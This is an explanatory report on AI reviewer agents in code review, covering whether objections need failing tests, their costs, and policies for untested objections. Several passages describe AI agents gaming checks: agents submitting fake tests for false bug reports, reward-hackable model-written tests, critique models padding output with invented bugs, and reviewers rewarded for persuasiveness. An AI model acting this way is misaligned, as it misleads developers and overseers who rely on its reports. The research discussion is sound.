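The complaint about prompts is partly right. The 26.0% rate is an average over prompts of mixed accuracy. In 1Password's breakdown, the rate was 15% with wrong guidance and 31% with carefully checked guidance, so bad guidance explains part of the low figure but not most of it. This comparison doesn't show the effect of the reasoning settings or the bans on testing, and 1Password accepts that its constraints may have limited the agents' performance.

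*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin) points out that the study has no human baseline, and that the first human repair was also defective in both projects where the paper lets readers check. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) lists arithmetic errors in the study and relevant earlier research that the study overlooked.

However, the 26.0% may be too high, because more than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, many patches escaped certain characters in the user's input before passing it to an unsafe component. This could stop the supplied attack, but another input might still get through. A proper repair would have replaced the component with a restricted one.

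The 26.0% is therefore a poor estimate of what agents can do in general. The evidence is stronger for a gap between blocking an attack and repairing a flaw, which Shen, Li and colleagues found when they applied increasingly demanding checks to 213 repair tasks. The three best agents stopped the supplied crash in more than 97% of tasks, but succeeded in 75% to 82% when the researchers tried several crashing inputs, and in roughly half when the program also had to keep its intended behaviour. The benchmark uses only vulnerabilities whose cause lies away from the visible crash, so the gap is probably smaller for simpler bugs.

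Success rates are also improving. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that about 45 of 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge were patched correctly in early 2026, up from 33 with a 2025 agent.

### When to close an objection

An objection with an admitted test should close when three conditions hold:

1. The frozen test passes on the revised code.
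2. The existing tests that passed before the revision still pass, as do any tests that the runner admitted earlier in the review.
3. The reviewer agent has made a fixed number of attempts to find a new failing case, and none has succeeded.

For the third condition, the reviewer agent can try another input of the same kind, another caller of the same code, or a part of the output that the first test ignored. A new failing case must concern the same claim as the first and must go through the same checks.

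P2Patch allowed four rounds with three attempts per round. These limits are a reasonable starting point, though nobody appears to have tested them in ordinary code review. If the last round still produces a valid failing case, the team should send the objection to a human maintainer instead of closing it.

In the keyboard example, the review might go like this:

| Round | Reviewer's input | Result | Author's next repair |
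|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[1]` | `TypeError` | Reject a first row that is an integer |
| 2 | `[None]` | `TypeError` | Reject any row that is not a sequence |
| 3 | `[]` | `IndexError` | Look up the first button only if there is one |
| 4 | `[[]]`, `[[], []]`, `[[], None]` | No failure | None needed |

The objection closes after the fourth round, and the three earlier tests go into the project's suite. The runner should also record the inputs that caused no failure, so that anyone who later finds a crash can see what the reviewer agent tried.

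## How much extra work does the rule put on reviewers?

At published prices, trying to write one test costs between about ten cents and five dollars. If a reviewer agent tried to write a test for every objection, a review could cost from 1.3 to nearly 12 times as much. Even so, a team that discards every objection that lacks a test will often lose more from missed defects than it spends on tests.

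The extra work has five parts:

| Work | When the team pays for it |
|---|---|
| Building an environment in which the code runs | Once per repository, plus upkeep |
| Writing and revising the test | For every objection, including those that never get a test |
| Repeated runs | For every test, and again after each repair |
| Checking the test against the claim | For every test that fails |
| Keeping the test or discarding it | Once per test, plus upkeep for those it keeps |

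### What a review costs without the rule

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a good baseline with its benchmark, CRBugBench. The benchmark contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two large private ones. Each task is a real pull request with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed.

In about half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the change was merged. In the rest, reviewers had missed it. The researchers found those bugs by starting from later bug fixes and looking up which pull request had last changed the repaired lines. A language model then removed cases where that pull request hadn't caused the bug. The researchers checked 40 bugs by hand and found that 37 were concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected.

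The reviewer agent works in a sandbox with the project, the change and its description, and nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three judge models vote on whether any of them matches the known bug.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in its top five findings in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. Its reviews took an average of 9.8 minutes and cost an average of $2.97. It could run code but did so in only 9.7% of its turns, or steps of work. Running code sometimes helped. In one review, the agent installed a development kit and built a small probe to prove that a library file was missing from the finished program.

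Agents' odds of detecting a usability bug were less than half their odds of detecting a functional one. For bugs visible in the change itself, the odds were 2.6 times as high as for bugs that required project knowledge, other files or a run of the program. Only 23% of the bugs in the private repositories were visible in the change, compared with 46% in the open-source ones, and detection there fell by as much as 25.5%. Bugs that are hard to see probably also take more work to test, because the test's author needs the same context that is missing from the change.

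The researchers tried two ways of finding more bugs without requiring tests. Prompting the reviewer to explore more widely raised detection by 5.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, at 1.10 times the cost, but didn't help Opus 5. Combining five separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised detection by 4.7 points, at 5.55 times the cost. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) also found that a simple reviewer matched or beat a multi-agent one while using far fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

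CRBugBench shows how much work the rule would add to a review. It doesn't show how many false objections the rule would remove, because it counts the known bugs an agent finds and leaves out false objections.

### Getting the code to run

A reviewer agent that only reads code needs a copy of the files. To run a test, it also needs the right language version, the libraries the project depends on, and sometimes a database or another service. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as recurring work, because somebody has to maintain a working environment for every repository and release, but doesn't estimate how much work it takes. A busy project can spread the work over hundreds of reviews, and many projects already have such an environment for their automatic tests. For a small project with few changes, maintaining the environment could be the largest part of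 the extra work.

Running code can also make the agent use more tokens and take longer. Lin and colleagues had agents repair 200 SWE-bench issues with and without permission to run code. With permission, Claude Code used more than twice as many tokens and took about twice as long, partly because it had to read the test output. Codex used at most 16% more tokens and took about the same time.

The two agents' repair rate was only 1.25 percentage points higher on average when they were allowed to run code, a difference that could easily be chance. So for many bugs, a capable agent may learn little from running code that it couldn't work out by reading. But in review, the test also has to convince an author agent that may not have worked out the bug itself.

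### The price of one test

Most published prices are for tools that start with a person's report of a real bug. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) puts the cheapest, Otter, at nine cents per report. *Echo* (2026) gives costs for both Echo and AssertFlip.

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to a reviewer agent's. Agents received 192 bug reports, half of them false, about seven large programs, including the browsers Chromium and Firefox. For each report, the agent had to write a working test or declare that it was impossible to write one.

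The AnyPoC system divides the work among three agents. The first checks the report's facts by reading the code, the second writes the test, and the third reruns the test in a fresh workspace without seeing the second agent's reasoning.

| Tool and model | Reports | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| Otter, GPT-4o | All true | $0.09 |
| ReProAgent, GPT-5-mini | All true | $0.14 |
| AssertFlip, GPT-4o | All true | $1.00 |
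| Echo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All true | $1.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | Half false | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC, GPT-5.2-Codex | Half false | $2.61 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Half false | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC, Opus 4.5 | Half false | $5.02 |

These prices allow a rough estimate for the rule. In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 made an average of 6.27 findings per review. If each one needs a test, then

cost with the rule = $2.97 + 6.27 × cost per test

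| Cost per test | Added per review | Total | Compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.14 (ReProAgent) | $0.88 | $3.85 | 1.3 times |
| $1.54 (Echo) | $9.66 | $12.63 | 4.3 times |
| $2.61 (AnyPoC, GPT-5.2-Codex) | $16.36 | $19.33 | 6.5 times |
| $5.02 (AnyPoC, Opus 4.5) | $31.48 | $34.45 | 11.6 times |

The estimate assumes that the environment already exists, that every finding needs a test, and that a test takes as much work in review as it did in these studies. The AnyPoC figures are the most relevant because they include false reports and the work of checking. They are probably too high for an ordinary project, since they cover projects as large as Chromium, which has 23 million lines of code. A reviewer agent has also just read the relevant code, so it may need to explore less. If only claims about behaviour need tests, the total falls further.

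Anthropic's *Code Review*, a commercial service, falls within this range. It uses several agents and then checks their findings against how the code behaves. A review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes on average, and the price rises with the number of findings to verify. Anthropic doesn't say that the check always involves a test.

The amount of work also varies between repositories. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) estimates that, for changes of the same size, each review finding takes 30% to 42% fewer tokens in well-structured code than in poorly structured code.

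Few studies report how long a test takes to write. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that strengthens a benchmark's tests in 18.5 minutes per task. Writing tests takes 42% of that time, or nearly eight minutes. At that rate, an agent would take about 47 minutes to write tests for six objections one after another, but it could write them in parallel.

A limit on revisions would reduce spending on attempts that won't succeed. When *ReProAgent* succeeded, it needed an average of 1.29 rounds of feedback, and 90% of its successes came within five rounds. A limit of five instead of 20 would therefore lose about one successful test in ten.

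### Running, checking and keeping the test

Repeated test runs use machine time but few tokens. Running a ten-second test three times on each of two versions takes one minute in total, and a ten-minute test takes an hour.

Checking the tests takes more work, but Zhao and colleagues' results show why it is needed. Working alone, Claude Code presented a supposed test for 92 of the 96 false reports, and Codex did so for 82. Some of these tests imitated the program without running the code in question, and others failed for unrelated reasons. With AnyPoC's checks, the numbers fell to 14 for Claude Code and 4 for Codex.

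That comparison is biased in AnyPoC's favor, because AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports. The 48 false reports filed by people give a fairer measure. AnyPoC accepted a bad test for eight of them (17%) with Opus 4.5 and for one (2%) with GPT-5.2-Codex. These are the closest published figures for *w*, the chance that a wrong objection gets a failing test, though the reports were about whole programs rather than new changes.

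AnyPoC roughly doubled the cost per report and gave up on 28 or 33 of the 96 true reports, depending on the model, but it left people far fewer bad tests to read. Running Claude Code twice cost nearly as much and left 366 tests to inspect, compared with 82 for AnyPoC.

AnyPoC saves money by reading before it writes any test. On average, this step caught 72% of the false reports that AnyPoC rejected. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured even cheaper checks at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Language models assessed warnings from a program that scans source code for bugs, for 0.11 to 12 cents per warning. The best method removed 94% to 98% of false warnings without running the code. The study covered only three common types of bug, but a team should probably try a check like this before paying for a test.

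Some of the extra work has lasting value. The tests that AnyPoC wrote helped uncover 121 new bugs, and developers added 46 of the tests to their projects. Each added test helps keep the bug from returning, but it also lengthens every later test run and may need updating when the program changes. The agent can also reuse what it learns about a project. When AnyPoC kept notes on how to build and test each program, the cost per report fell by 7% and it wrote 65 valid tests instead of 56.

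### Reviews that find nothing important

A review that raises no objections needs no tests, so the amount of extra work depends on how often reviewers object. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports a small pilot in which an agent from one company completed a task and an agent from another reviewed the answer. The 20 tasks involved reading and analysing one codebase without changing it.

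**Eight of the 20 reviews contained a finding that mattered.** With so few tasks, the true share of useful reviews could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. An agent wrote the tasks, and a single Claude model judged the findings without a human check.

When every task was reviewed, 60% of the reviews therefore found nothing important. The pilot doesn't show that anyone could have picked out those 12 tasks beforehand. Xu and Chen have started a larger study of whether small models can identify such tasks from details like the type of task and how long it took. They had to restart data collection after discovering that their software counted some crashed reviews as complete, and they have no results yet.

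### When does the rule pay for itself?

The rule pays when the handling cost of the false objections it removes exceeds the cost of the tests plus the expected cost of the real defects it loses. As before, let *r* be the share of objections that are right, and *s* and *w* the chances that a right objection and a wrong one get a failing test. Let *c* be the average cost of trying to write and check a test, *h* the cost of handling a false objection, and *d* the expected cost of discarding a right one. Then the condition, per objection, is

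(1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)*h* > *c* + *r*(1 − *s*)*d*

*c* should include the upkeep of the environment divided by the number of objections, and *d* should account for the chance that another reviewer or a later test catches the defect anyway.

Suppose there are 100 objections, with *r* at 40%, *s* at 60% and *w* at 10%, as in the earlier invented example. Each test costs $5. Handling a false objection costs $20, for 15 minutes of a developer's time at $80 an hour. Developers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, according to Du and colleagues. Losing a real defect costs $100, which is only an illustrative figure.

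| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Handling avoided | 54 false objections × $20 | +$1,080 |
| Tests | 100 attempts × $5 | −$500 |
| Defects lost | 16 right objections × $100 | −$1,600 |
| Net result | | −$1,020 |

The team loses money under the rule, and would still lose $520 if the tests were free. With these inputs, the rule saves money only if a lost defect costs less than about $36, or 27 minutes of the developer's time.

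The next table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Lower value | Net result | Higher value | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a test (*c*) | $0.14 | −$534 | $10 | −$1,520 |
| Handling a false objection (*h*) | $2 | −$1,992 | $40 | +$60 |
| Wrong objections that get a test (*w*) | 2% | −$924 | 50% | −$1,500 |
| Right objections that get a test (*s*) | 45% | −$1,620 | 90% | +$180 |
| Losing a real defect (*d*) | $10 | +$420 | $5,000 | −$79,420 |

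The result depends most on the cost of a lost defect, because that cost can range from a few dollars to thousands. The reviewer agent's skill at writing tests, *s*, is the most useful input for a team to improve. Raising it from 60% to 90% turns the loss into a small gain.

Objections also cost money to handle, but much less when no human reads them. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured the cost of having coding agents repair pull requests after an external checker reported problems. The average ranged from $0.17 per pull request with Claude Sonnet 5.5 to $1.73 with the larger Claude Fable 5.1. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents couldn't run any tests.

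If a false objection costs $1.73, removing 54 of them saves about $93. For the rule to save money, the tests would then have to cost less than 93 cents each, even if the rule didn't cause reviewers to miss any real defects. Wynter's figure doesn't include the damage a needless edit can do, which may matter more than the token cost.

The condition also leaves out how a good test helps the author agent. In a simple repair system with up to five attempts per issue, feedback from ReProAgent's tests raised the number of issues fixed from 293 to 346 out of 800. A team that values this help can subtract it from the extra work of producing the tests.

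### Should the rule apply only to risky changes?

Concentrating expensive checks on risky changes, as Meta's engineers do, is a common way to save money. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends independent analysis and extra tests for high-risk changes instead of the same review for every change. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) applies a similar idea to the individual steps of a coding agent's work, verifying a step when the agent seems unsure or when the step is important or likely to do harm.

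This works well for deciding where to spend money on tests but not where to discard objections, because a missed defect is most expensive in a risky change. The strict rule makes more sense in low-risk code when people have to read the objections. In the example, the team gains $420 if a missed defect costs $10. For a risky change, a team should pay for the attempt to write a test but keep the objection if the attempt fails.

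The team also needs a way to recognise risky changes before the review. Changes to files that handle payments, passwords or personal data are obvious candidates. Larger changes and those that mix several kinds of edits are also worth flagging, because agents in CRBugBench were less likely to find the bug in them.

A team can also require different evidence for different types of objection. Users of Anthropic's code review service can write such requirements into a file in the repository, for instance that any claim about behaviour must cite a line of source code. The same file could require a failing test for an alleged crash but only a citation for a missing permission check. Users can also limit the service to pull requests they select.

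## What should happen to an objection without a test?

A team can handle an objection without a test in several ways, each with a different drawback. It can discard the objection, keep it as optional advice, require tests only for claims about behaviour, accept another kind of evidence, or ask a person to decide.

Suppose a change adds an order-history page to an online shop. The reviewer agent raises four objections, and all four are right:

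- The page crashes for a customer who has never ordered anything.
- Any customer can open another customer's orders, because the page doesn't check permissions.
- The page is slow because it sends the database a separate query for each order.
- A new function has a confusing interface. It takes the end date before the start date, so programmers will probably mix them up.

The agent writes a failing test for the crash. It can't test the permissions or the query, because the sandbox has neither the shop's sign-in service nor its database. It also can't write a failing test for the confusing interface, because no input makes the interface fail.

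| Policy for untested objections | Crash (tested) | Missing permission check | Slow query | Confusing interface | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost | Real defects get through |
| Keep as advice | Kept | Kept, but the author may ignore it | Kept, but the author may ignore it | Kept, but the author may ignore it | An author agent may act on bad advice |
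| Require tests only for claims about behaviour | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Serious faults can be the hardest to test |
| Accept a written trace of the code | Kept | Kept if the trace shows that nothing checks the customer | Kept as a claim about the number of queries, not the delay | Lost | The trace may be wrong |
| Ask a person | Kept | The person decides | The person decides | The person decides | It takes people's time |

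Requiring tests only for claims about behaviour would discard the two more serious untested objections here and keep the mildest. The argument for this policy is that a test can settle many claims about behaviour, but most comments about design can't be turned into tests. *What makes an AI code review agent actually work*, from the review-tool vendor Kodus, recommends a softer version. It starts with quick checks such as compilers and existing tests, adds a purpose-built test where the claim justifies the effort, and leaves the rest to a model's judgement. Under that version, the permission objection would still be considered.

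### The case for discarding

People stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, and then they miss its correct objections too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give this as the reason why OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its own code reviewer. They weigh the value of showing an objection roughly as follows, where *p* is the chance that it is right, *S* the cost it would save, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the further harm done by a false alarm:

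*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

In the earlier invented example, 16 right objections and 54 wrong ones had no test, so *p* is about 23%. If checking an objection costs $20 and a false alarm does no further harm, showing the objection is worthwhile when the defect would cost more than about $88. The missing permission check would probably cost more than that, but the confusing interface might not.

This is an argument for discarding doubtful objections, but an untested objection isn't necessarily doubtful. OpenAI's reviewer can run code but doesn't have to supply a failing test. Inside the company, authors still changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

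The argument about trust also applies less well to author agents, because they don't lose patience with a noisy reviewer. They tend to give in to its objections, so the harm comes from needless edits.

### Can advice stay optional?

Objections with weaker evidence can still be right most of the time, which is the best reason to keep them as advice. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool that looks for mistakes in mathematical statements written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The tool flagged 47 statements after finding a counterexample or a contradiction, and only two of those flags were wrong. It flagged another 38 for having an unnecessary assumption, and eight of those flags were wrong. It presents these weaker flags as remarks rather than verdicts. Discarding them would have avoided eight mistakes but lost 30 correct flags.

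Even with the remarks, the tool found only 5% to 8% of the faulty statements. Most of those it missed were consistent and true but didn't express what their authors had meant. Code reviewers have the same difficulty when a program behaves sensibly but doesn't do what was requested.

In the vendor guide *How Accurate Is AI Code Review?*, Shah (2026) suggests judging comments that can block a change mainly on precision, and giving recall more weight for optional comments. That is reasonable if developers are free to ignore the optional ones.

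Agents might not treat optional advice as optional. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a reviewer agent raised 508 findings about 20 documents, such as specifications and task lists, and marked 75 as blocking. The instructions called for one review per document, after which the agent should fix the blocking findings and hand the rest to the user. Yet 30 of the repeat reviews followed a report with no blocking findings. A team that wants advice to stay optional should therefore send it to a person or at least, as Imbue did, tell the author agent to act only when it is confident.

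### Semi-formal reasoning

A written trace follows the code step by step and explains what it will do. This is useful when the code can't run in the sandbox, but an agent can easily skip a step or guess. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tried to prevent this at Meta with a method they call semi-formal reasoning. The agent has to fill in a fixed template before it answers. To decide whether two patches would get the same test results, it must write down:

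1. what each patch changes and what the tests check
2. for each test, the path through the code under each patch, and whether the test will pass
3. a test that gives different results, or the reason why there is none
4. a conclusion that follows from the earlier entries

The agent can search and read the whole project but can't run it.

In one case from Django, two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year:

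```
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]     # patch 1
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)        # patch 2
```

For the year 476, both patches seem to give "76", and an agent without the template concluded that they were equivalent. With the template, the agent looked up `format` and found that the file defines its own function of that name. That function expects a date rather than a number, so the first patch crashes.

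Ugare and Chandra measured the method on three kinds of task: comparing patches, answering questions about code, and locating bugs. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.5, which could explore the project in both conditions:

| Task | Cases | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two similar-looking or otherwise difficult patches | 170 | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Compare an agent's patch with the official repair | 200 | 87.0% | 93.0% |
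| Answer questions about how code behaves | 15 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| Locate every part of a bug within five guesses | 90 | 43.3% | 47.8% |

On the difficult pairs, most of the improvement came from fewer false claims that the patches differed. The agent made that mistake on 22% of equivalent pairs without the template and 7% with it. It missed 21% of real differences without the template and 17% with it. This is encouraging for code review, because wrongly claiming a difference is similar to raising a false objection.

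The template also made the agent take 2.8 times as many steps on those pairs. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score on comparisons with official repairs from 84.5% to 91.5% but hardly changed scores on the other two kinds of task.

A reviewer agent would have a harder job than the agents in the two patch experiments, because those agents could read the tests that defined correct behaviour, and one also had the official repair. No published experiment appears to show how well such traces separate right objections from wrong ones on a new change.

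A tidy format doesn't make evidence reliable. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* gave reviewers an organised but unchecked summary of the changed code, the requirements and the work that might be missing. On 32 Django patches, GPT-4.1 with this summary caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the correct ones.

### What a trace can show that a test can't

A trace can establish a claim about every path, whereas a test shows only what happened on the inputs someone tried. In the shop example, the reviewer agent could follow each route to the order page and show that none of them checks that the customer owns the order. A trace could also show that an objection is wrong because every caller rejects an empty list before the faulty line.

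Running a test is a better way to see what the program does than reading the code. Finding the crash in the Django example took careful reading, but running the first patch on the year 476 would have revealed it at once. Ugare and Chandra found that even with the template, the agent sometimes skipped part of a path or guessed what a library function did from its name. It also found real differences between patches and wrongly dismissed them.

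A longer trace can make a wrong answer more convincing. In one case, an agent was asked whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a real case in which the directory could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. It had overlooked a later step that already handled that case. A reviewer agent could similarly support a false objection with five accurate steps.

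Software can check some of these steps. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025), a language model turns an agent's explanation into formal claims, which program-analysis tools try to verify. According to the programme of PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference, this method caught six of the agent's eight wrong judgements on 20 questions about whether programs were equivalent.

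*Agentic Interpretation* is stricter and counts a fault as witnessed only if the system running the agent has reproduced it and a declared oracle identifies the result as wrong. A team that accepts written traces can keep this distinction by labelling those objections "traced" rather than "reproduced", though neither label settles a dispute about what the program should do.

### Drop it unless confirmed, or keep it unless refuted?

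Some objections remain uncertain after every available check, so a team needs a default for handling them. The choice of default can matter more than the quality of the reviewer.

Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* is a vendor's own account of changing that default. Kodus tests its reviewer on 136 known bugs from five repositories. One stage proposes findings, and a verification stage removes those that look unconvincing. In one run, the verification stage discarded seven serious findings, including a race condition and a flaw that let users make the server fetch an address of their choice, because it counted uncertainty about a finding as evidence against it.

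**Kodus then let the verification stage discard a finding only if there was a concrete reason to refute it, and recall of delivered findings roughly doubled in that comparison.** The stage had also been dismissing some claims about behaviour as "opinion", and correcting this recovered eight more findings. A team that requires tests only for claims about behaviour could misclassify claims in the same way.

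Kodus acknowledges that a more permissive filter lets through more false findings, but doesn't say how many this change added. The number of known bugs found could also vary by about six between runs, so the eight recovered findings are weaker evidence than the doubling.

Asking several models to vote improved precision only slightly. Kodus started with 83 true findings and 294 false ones, and had several verifiers try to refute each. After a majority vote, 52 true findings and 159 false ones remained. The vote removed 46% of the false findings but also 37% of the true ones, so precision rose from 22% to 25%.

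Independent work gives some support to both defaults. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) found that some open-source security scanners silently lose real vulnerabilities in their filtering steps. One scanner downgrades any finding that only the language model supports, even when the model is right.

But a filter doesn't have to lose many real findings. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) used a second model to judge the findings a security-testing agent proposed. The full system kept 93.8% of the findings that a model grader labeled true. This still missed the target Moutesidis had set in advance, because the margin of error extended down to 87.5%, below the 90% limit.

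A rule that keeps objections unless they are refuted can still remove many of them. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a suspected vulnerability survives the first stage only if no opposing agent refutes it from the code and another agent makes a plausible case for it. This stage removed about 63% of roughly 171 candidates, and a second round of argument removed about 42% of the rest. These percentages don't show how many of the removed candidates were real vulnerabilities.

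*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* provides the best evidence against keeping every uncertain objection. Its system reviewed 121 patches, using automatic checks where it could, and passed the 85 unresolved patches to a small language model. The model could answer "uncertain" but did so for only 13 of them, and it made 19 of the system's 21 false rejections. A stronger model might do better, but giving a reviewer the option to answer "uncertain" doesn't ensure that the reviewer will use it.

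The default should depend on why the test is missing. *PROBE* allows a bug to be confirmed by reasoning only when it can't be demonstrated in the sandbox, for example because it needs a network connection or particular timing. If the agent can't get the faulty input past the program's earlier checks, *PROBE* treats this as evidence against the bug. By that standard, the permission objection in the shop example should be kept because the sandbox lacks the sign-in service, but an alleged crash should be dropped if earlier checks stop every attempt to trigger it.

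A technical failure is not evidence against an objection. In *QASecClaw* (2026), a language model filters warnings from a security scanner. If the model times out or returns an unreadable answer, the system keeps every warning in the batch. Teams should also record what their filters discard and why. In one Kodus run, a broken severity check left the user with an empty review even though the reviewer had raised ten findings.

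### When a person decides

A person is most useful when the objection depends on what the project wants. A maintainer may know at once whether colleagues at the same company are allowed to see each other's orders, or whether the unusual order of the dates matches the rest of the code. Testing and tracing cannot reveal what the project wants if nobody has written it down.

But people are often unsure too. One of *PROBE*'s researchers graded 180 reported bugs without seeing the verdicts of a panel of AI models, and was unsure about 43 of them (24%). The panel confirmed 35 of those 43. An objection sent to a person may therefore remain unresolved, especially if the person doesn't maintain the project.

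It makes sense to ask people to review only the uncertain objections that could have serious consequences if missed, and to tell them what the agent tried. "No test, because the sandbox has no sign-in service" is much more useful to a maintainer than "unverified".

### What reviewers learn to look for

A reviewer agent that gets credit only for failing tests has a reason not to mention design problems, as well as a reason to favour easy edge cases. No published experiment appears to have measured this, but a few related results make it plausible.

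Scoring reviews can encourage bad habits. When OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, human raters judged, among other things, whether each critique caught a known bug and how comprehensive it was. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) explains that a model can usually raise both ratings by writing a longer critique that covers more points. The raters therefore also recorded invented bugs and nitpicks.

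Rewarding any failing test would have a similar weakness. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tests that language models had written to make a benchmark reject wrong solutions, and found that 61.9% of them failed on the correct solution. These tests served a different purpose from a reviewer's, but they show how easily a model can earn credit for a bad test if nobody checks it against correct code.

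Agents already favour faults that are easy to demonstrate. *PROBE* compared the bugs that agents reported with the ones that maintainers later fixed:

| | Agents' findings | Maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Needs only a particular input to trigger | 83.9% | 74.3% |
| Needs a particular environment | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Needs someone to look at the output | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
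| No handling for a supported kind of input | 7.7% | 18.0% |

These agents weren't working for a reward based on failing tests, which would probably strengthen the preference.

*PROBE* also ran the property-based testing agent from Maaz and colleagues on its Python projects, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent reported 97 bugs, and 15.5% of its reports matched bugs that maintainers later fixed. *PROBE*'s own system, which used the same model to read the code in small portions, reported 1,412 bugs, of which 6.7% matched. The testing agent was right more often by this measure, but it found only 0.9% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, while *PROBE*'s system found 6.1%. The two systems differ in more than their use of tests, so the requirement to test can't explain the whole gap.

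A better reward would give credit for a test only after it passes the neutral runner's checks, and would subtract points for false objections, as DARPA did. It would also give some credit for useful objections about design, based on a maintainer's verdict on a random sample of them. Measuring usefulness by whether the author changed the code would cover more objections, but it works badly when the author is an agent that gives in to complaints, because the reviewer could then earn more by sounding persuasive than by being right.
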